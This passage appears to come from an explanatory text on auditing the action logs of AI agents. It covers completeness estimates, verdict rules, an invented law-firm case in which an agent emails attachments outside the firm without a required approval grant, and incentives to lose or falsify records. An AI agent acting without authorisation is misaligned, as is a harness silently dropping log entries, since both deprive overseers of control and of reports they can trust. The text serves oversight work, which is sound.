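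Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the shortcut also requires independent trials. Suppose the 300 entries come from 30 runs, ten from each, and the harness always records a whole run or loses all of it. The auditor has then made only 30 independent checks, so the limit is about 10%.

### Five states of evidence about one claim

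An estimate describes how complete a log is, but an overseer often has to decide whether a particular claim is true. Zhao defines three possible verdicts for a claim that every action of some kind followed a policy:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records include every such action, and each one complied.
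- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds. The auditor names the record that is missing.

Zhao illustrates them with a teaching example set in an invented firm, similar to a law firm. No agent was run. The firm's AI agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". That is too vague to check, so Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Under version 3 of policy P-7, each of these emails needs a grant, which is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent.

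The relevant records are the log the agent keeps, an authorization server's record of the grants, and a mail gateway's record of what leaves the firm. Zhao then varies the evidence.

| State | Evidence | Verdict | Record that decides it, or would |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | March claim undecidable | The gateway's and server's logs for March |
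| B | All three logs agree about email tx-19 | This email complied | The server's record of a grant approved before sending |
| C | The gateway delivered tx-23, and the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window | March claim contradicted | The server's grant log, which is complete and has no matching grant |
| D | The agent's entry for tx-31 names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email | The server's lost log |
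| E | The gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, and the agent's signed log has three | Undecidable for the fourth email | A gateway record of which program sent it |

State B settles the question for only one email. To support the claim for the whole month, the auditor would have to match every delivery in a complete gateway log to a valid grant.

In State C, somebody using the account of a user named Alvarez apparently clicked "confirm" before the email went out. But the agent's own interface recorded that click, and P-7 requires a grant from the server. One email sent without that grant is enough to contradict the claim. The verdict doesn't establish what Alvarez intended or who is legally responsible.

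In State D, as in State C, the auditor can't find a grant. But the server's log was complete in State C, so a grant would have been in it. In State D, a grant may have existed and disappeared with the log. Zhao therefore treats the lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping and doesn't report a policy violation.

In State E, the log's hash chain and signature are valid, but by the same-records lemma they can't rule out an omission. The fourth email has no grant, so it would contradict the claim if the agent sent it, but a person could have sent it because people share the account. If the gateway recorded which program sent each email, the firm could settle such cases in future.

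Zhao has not tested whether auditors using these rules reach the right verdicts. The proposed test is to plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some of the records, and count how often auditors wrongly report a violation or fail to recognise that the evidence is insufficient.

### A form for reporting the result

The auditor's report should keep the emitter's score beside the figures that test it. For the March refund log, it could look like this:

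```
claim:               the log contains at least 95% of the agent's actions
emitter_value:       0.95  (950 of 1,000 expected actions)
recomputed_value:    0.95  (same list, no gap)
witnessed_estimate:  0.90  (360 of 400; 95% interval 0.87 to 0.93)
                     0.80 if the odds ratio is 3
not_witnessed:       child processes; refunds staff make on the web page
not_established:     that the bank paid the refunds in the log
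                     that the logged reasons are why the agent paid
                     that harness versions after March log as much
verdict:             contradicted, at 95% confidence
```

The recomputed value matches the emitter's exactly, so a reader who saw only those two lines would think the score had passed its test. If the auditor also scores the evidence with a method such as the maturity model, that score needs its own line, because it measures whether a reader can reconstruct a decision.

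The verdict includes a confidence level because it rests on an estimate, while Zhao's rules allow no sampling error. The verdict is fairly safe here because shared blind spots would make the true figure even lower. For the true figure to be 95%, only ten actions could be missing from both records, which would require an odds ratio of about 0.15. A claim that the log contains at least 85% of actions would be harder to judge. The interval supports it, but an odds ratio of 3 would make it false, so the auditor should report it as undecidable unless the monitor took a random sample. Testing the stronger claim that the log is complete requires no estimate, because one genuine action missing from the log disproves it.

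The "not witnessed" line should describe the actions without guessing how many there were. It should also name who runs the witness if the witness might not be independent.

The line for what the record does not establish comes from Brandes, who lists ten questions that a record of a decision should answer. One is what the resulting status does not establish, because people tend to read a status too broadly. "Contradicted" and "0.90" are as easy to misread as "released" is in one of Brandes's invented cases. In that case, a company approves an image for a single web page in three countries for six months, and someone who later sees only "released" might use it in a paid advertisement, which the licence doesn't allow.

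Organisations rarely volunteer such limits. Brandes examined 25 published statements in which online platforms explained, as EU law requires, why they had restricted someone's content or account. Only five addressed what the restriction did not establish, and they did so only through a yes-or-no field about whether the content was illegal. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the coding.

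Making the field compulsory would not be enough. One platform had filled a required field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", French for "empty". As Brandes writes, "Requiring a field produces an entry, not an answer." A useful test of an entry is whether it could appear in any other report. "Logs may be incomplete" could appear in any of them, but "Refunds that staff make on the web page are outside this estimate" tells the reader where to look.

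Even specific answers can be false. Brandes took an accurate record of a split decision, rewrote the dissenting votes as agreement, and found that the false version passed all four automated checks in the study. Only a comparison with a log kept by someone else would have exposed it. The auditor should therefore complete the form instead of the emitter.

### Who should bear the cost of a missing record

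Zhao asks whether silence in a record should ever count as a violation, but leaves the question open. In States C and D, the firm does better if it loses the server's log, because the verdict changes from "contradicted" to "undecidable". If an undecidable verdict carries no penalty, a firm that has broken its policy has a reason to lose the evidence. The firm also chose the logging system and could have paid for a backup, while a customer harmed by the agent could do neither.

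European Union law already applies this reasoning to some missing evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) governs liability for defective products, including software. If a claimant shows that a claim for compensation is plausible and the defendant then fails to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to prove otherwise. The rule applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It concerns evidence that the defendant has, so it may not help a claimant when the log never existed. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so an unapproved refund by itself would probably fall outside it.

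The argument against penalties is that they fall first on emitters that admit their gaps. If a harness writes a gap marker, the overseer has something to punish, but if it silently drops the entry, its record looks complete. Pressure can also distort records that people keep. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), the practitioner survey mentioned earlier, also found evidence that employees resist record-keeping imposed on them. Brandes summarises one account from the survey in which staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

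A small calculation shows why the right penalty is hard to choose. Suppose a proven violation costs the company 50, and a hidden gap costs 200 if somebody discovers it.

| Chance of discovering a hidden gap | Expected cost of hiding it | To encourage admissions, an admitted gap must cost | To stop the company losing evidence, it must cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | Less than 20 | More than 50 |
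| 40% | 80 | Less than 80 | More than 50 |

No penalty achieves both aims at 10%. A penalty of 60 would achieve both at 40%, but it would penalize a company that accidentally lost an hour of logs more than one that made an unapproved refund, which is hard to defend.

An outside record makes the choice easier because the company then gains less from losing its own. If the payment processor's ledger and the managers' approval system cover the missing hour, the auditor can use them to check the refunds, and an admitted gap needs little or no penalty. If nothing else covers that hour, the company should have to show that the refunds were approved, or lose permission to let the agent make refunds unsupervised until it fixes the logging. The heaviest penalty should be for gaps that the company knew about and hid.

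A gap that the harness reports within minutes, before any customer has complained, is less likely to be an excuse than one the company first mentions when the auditor asks for the log.
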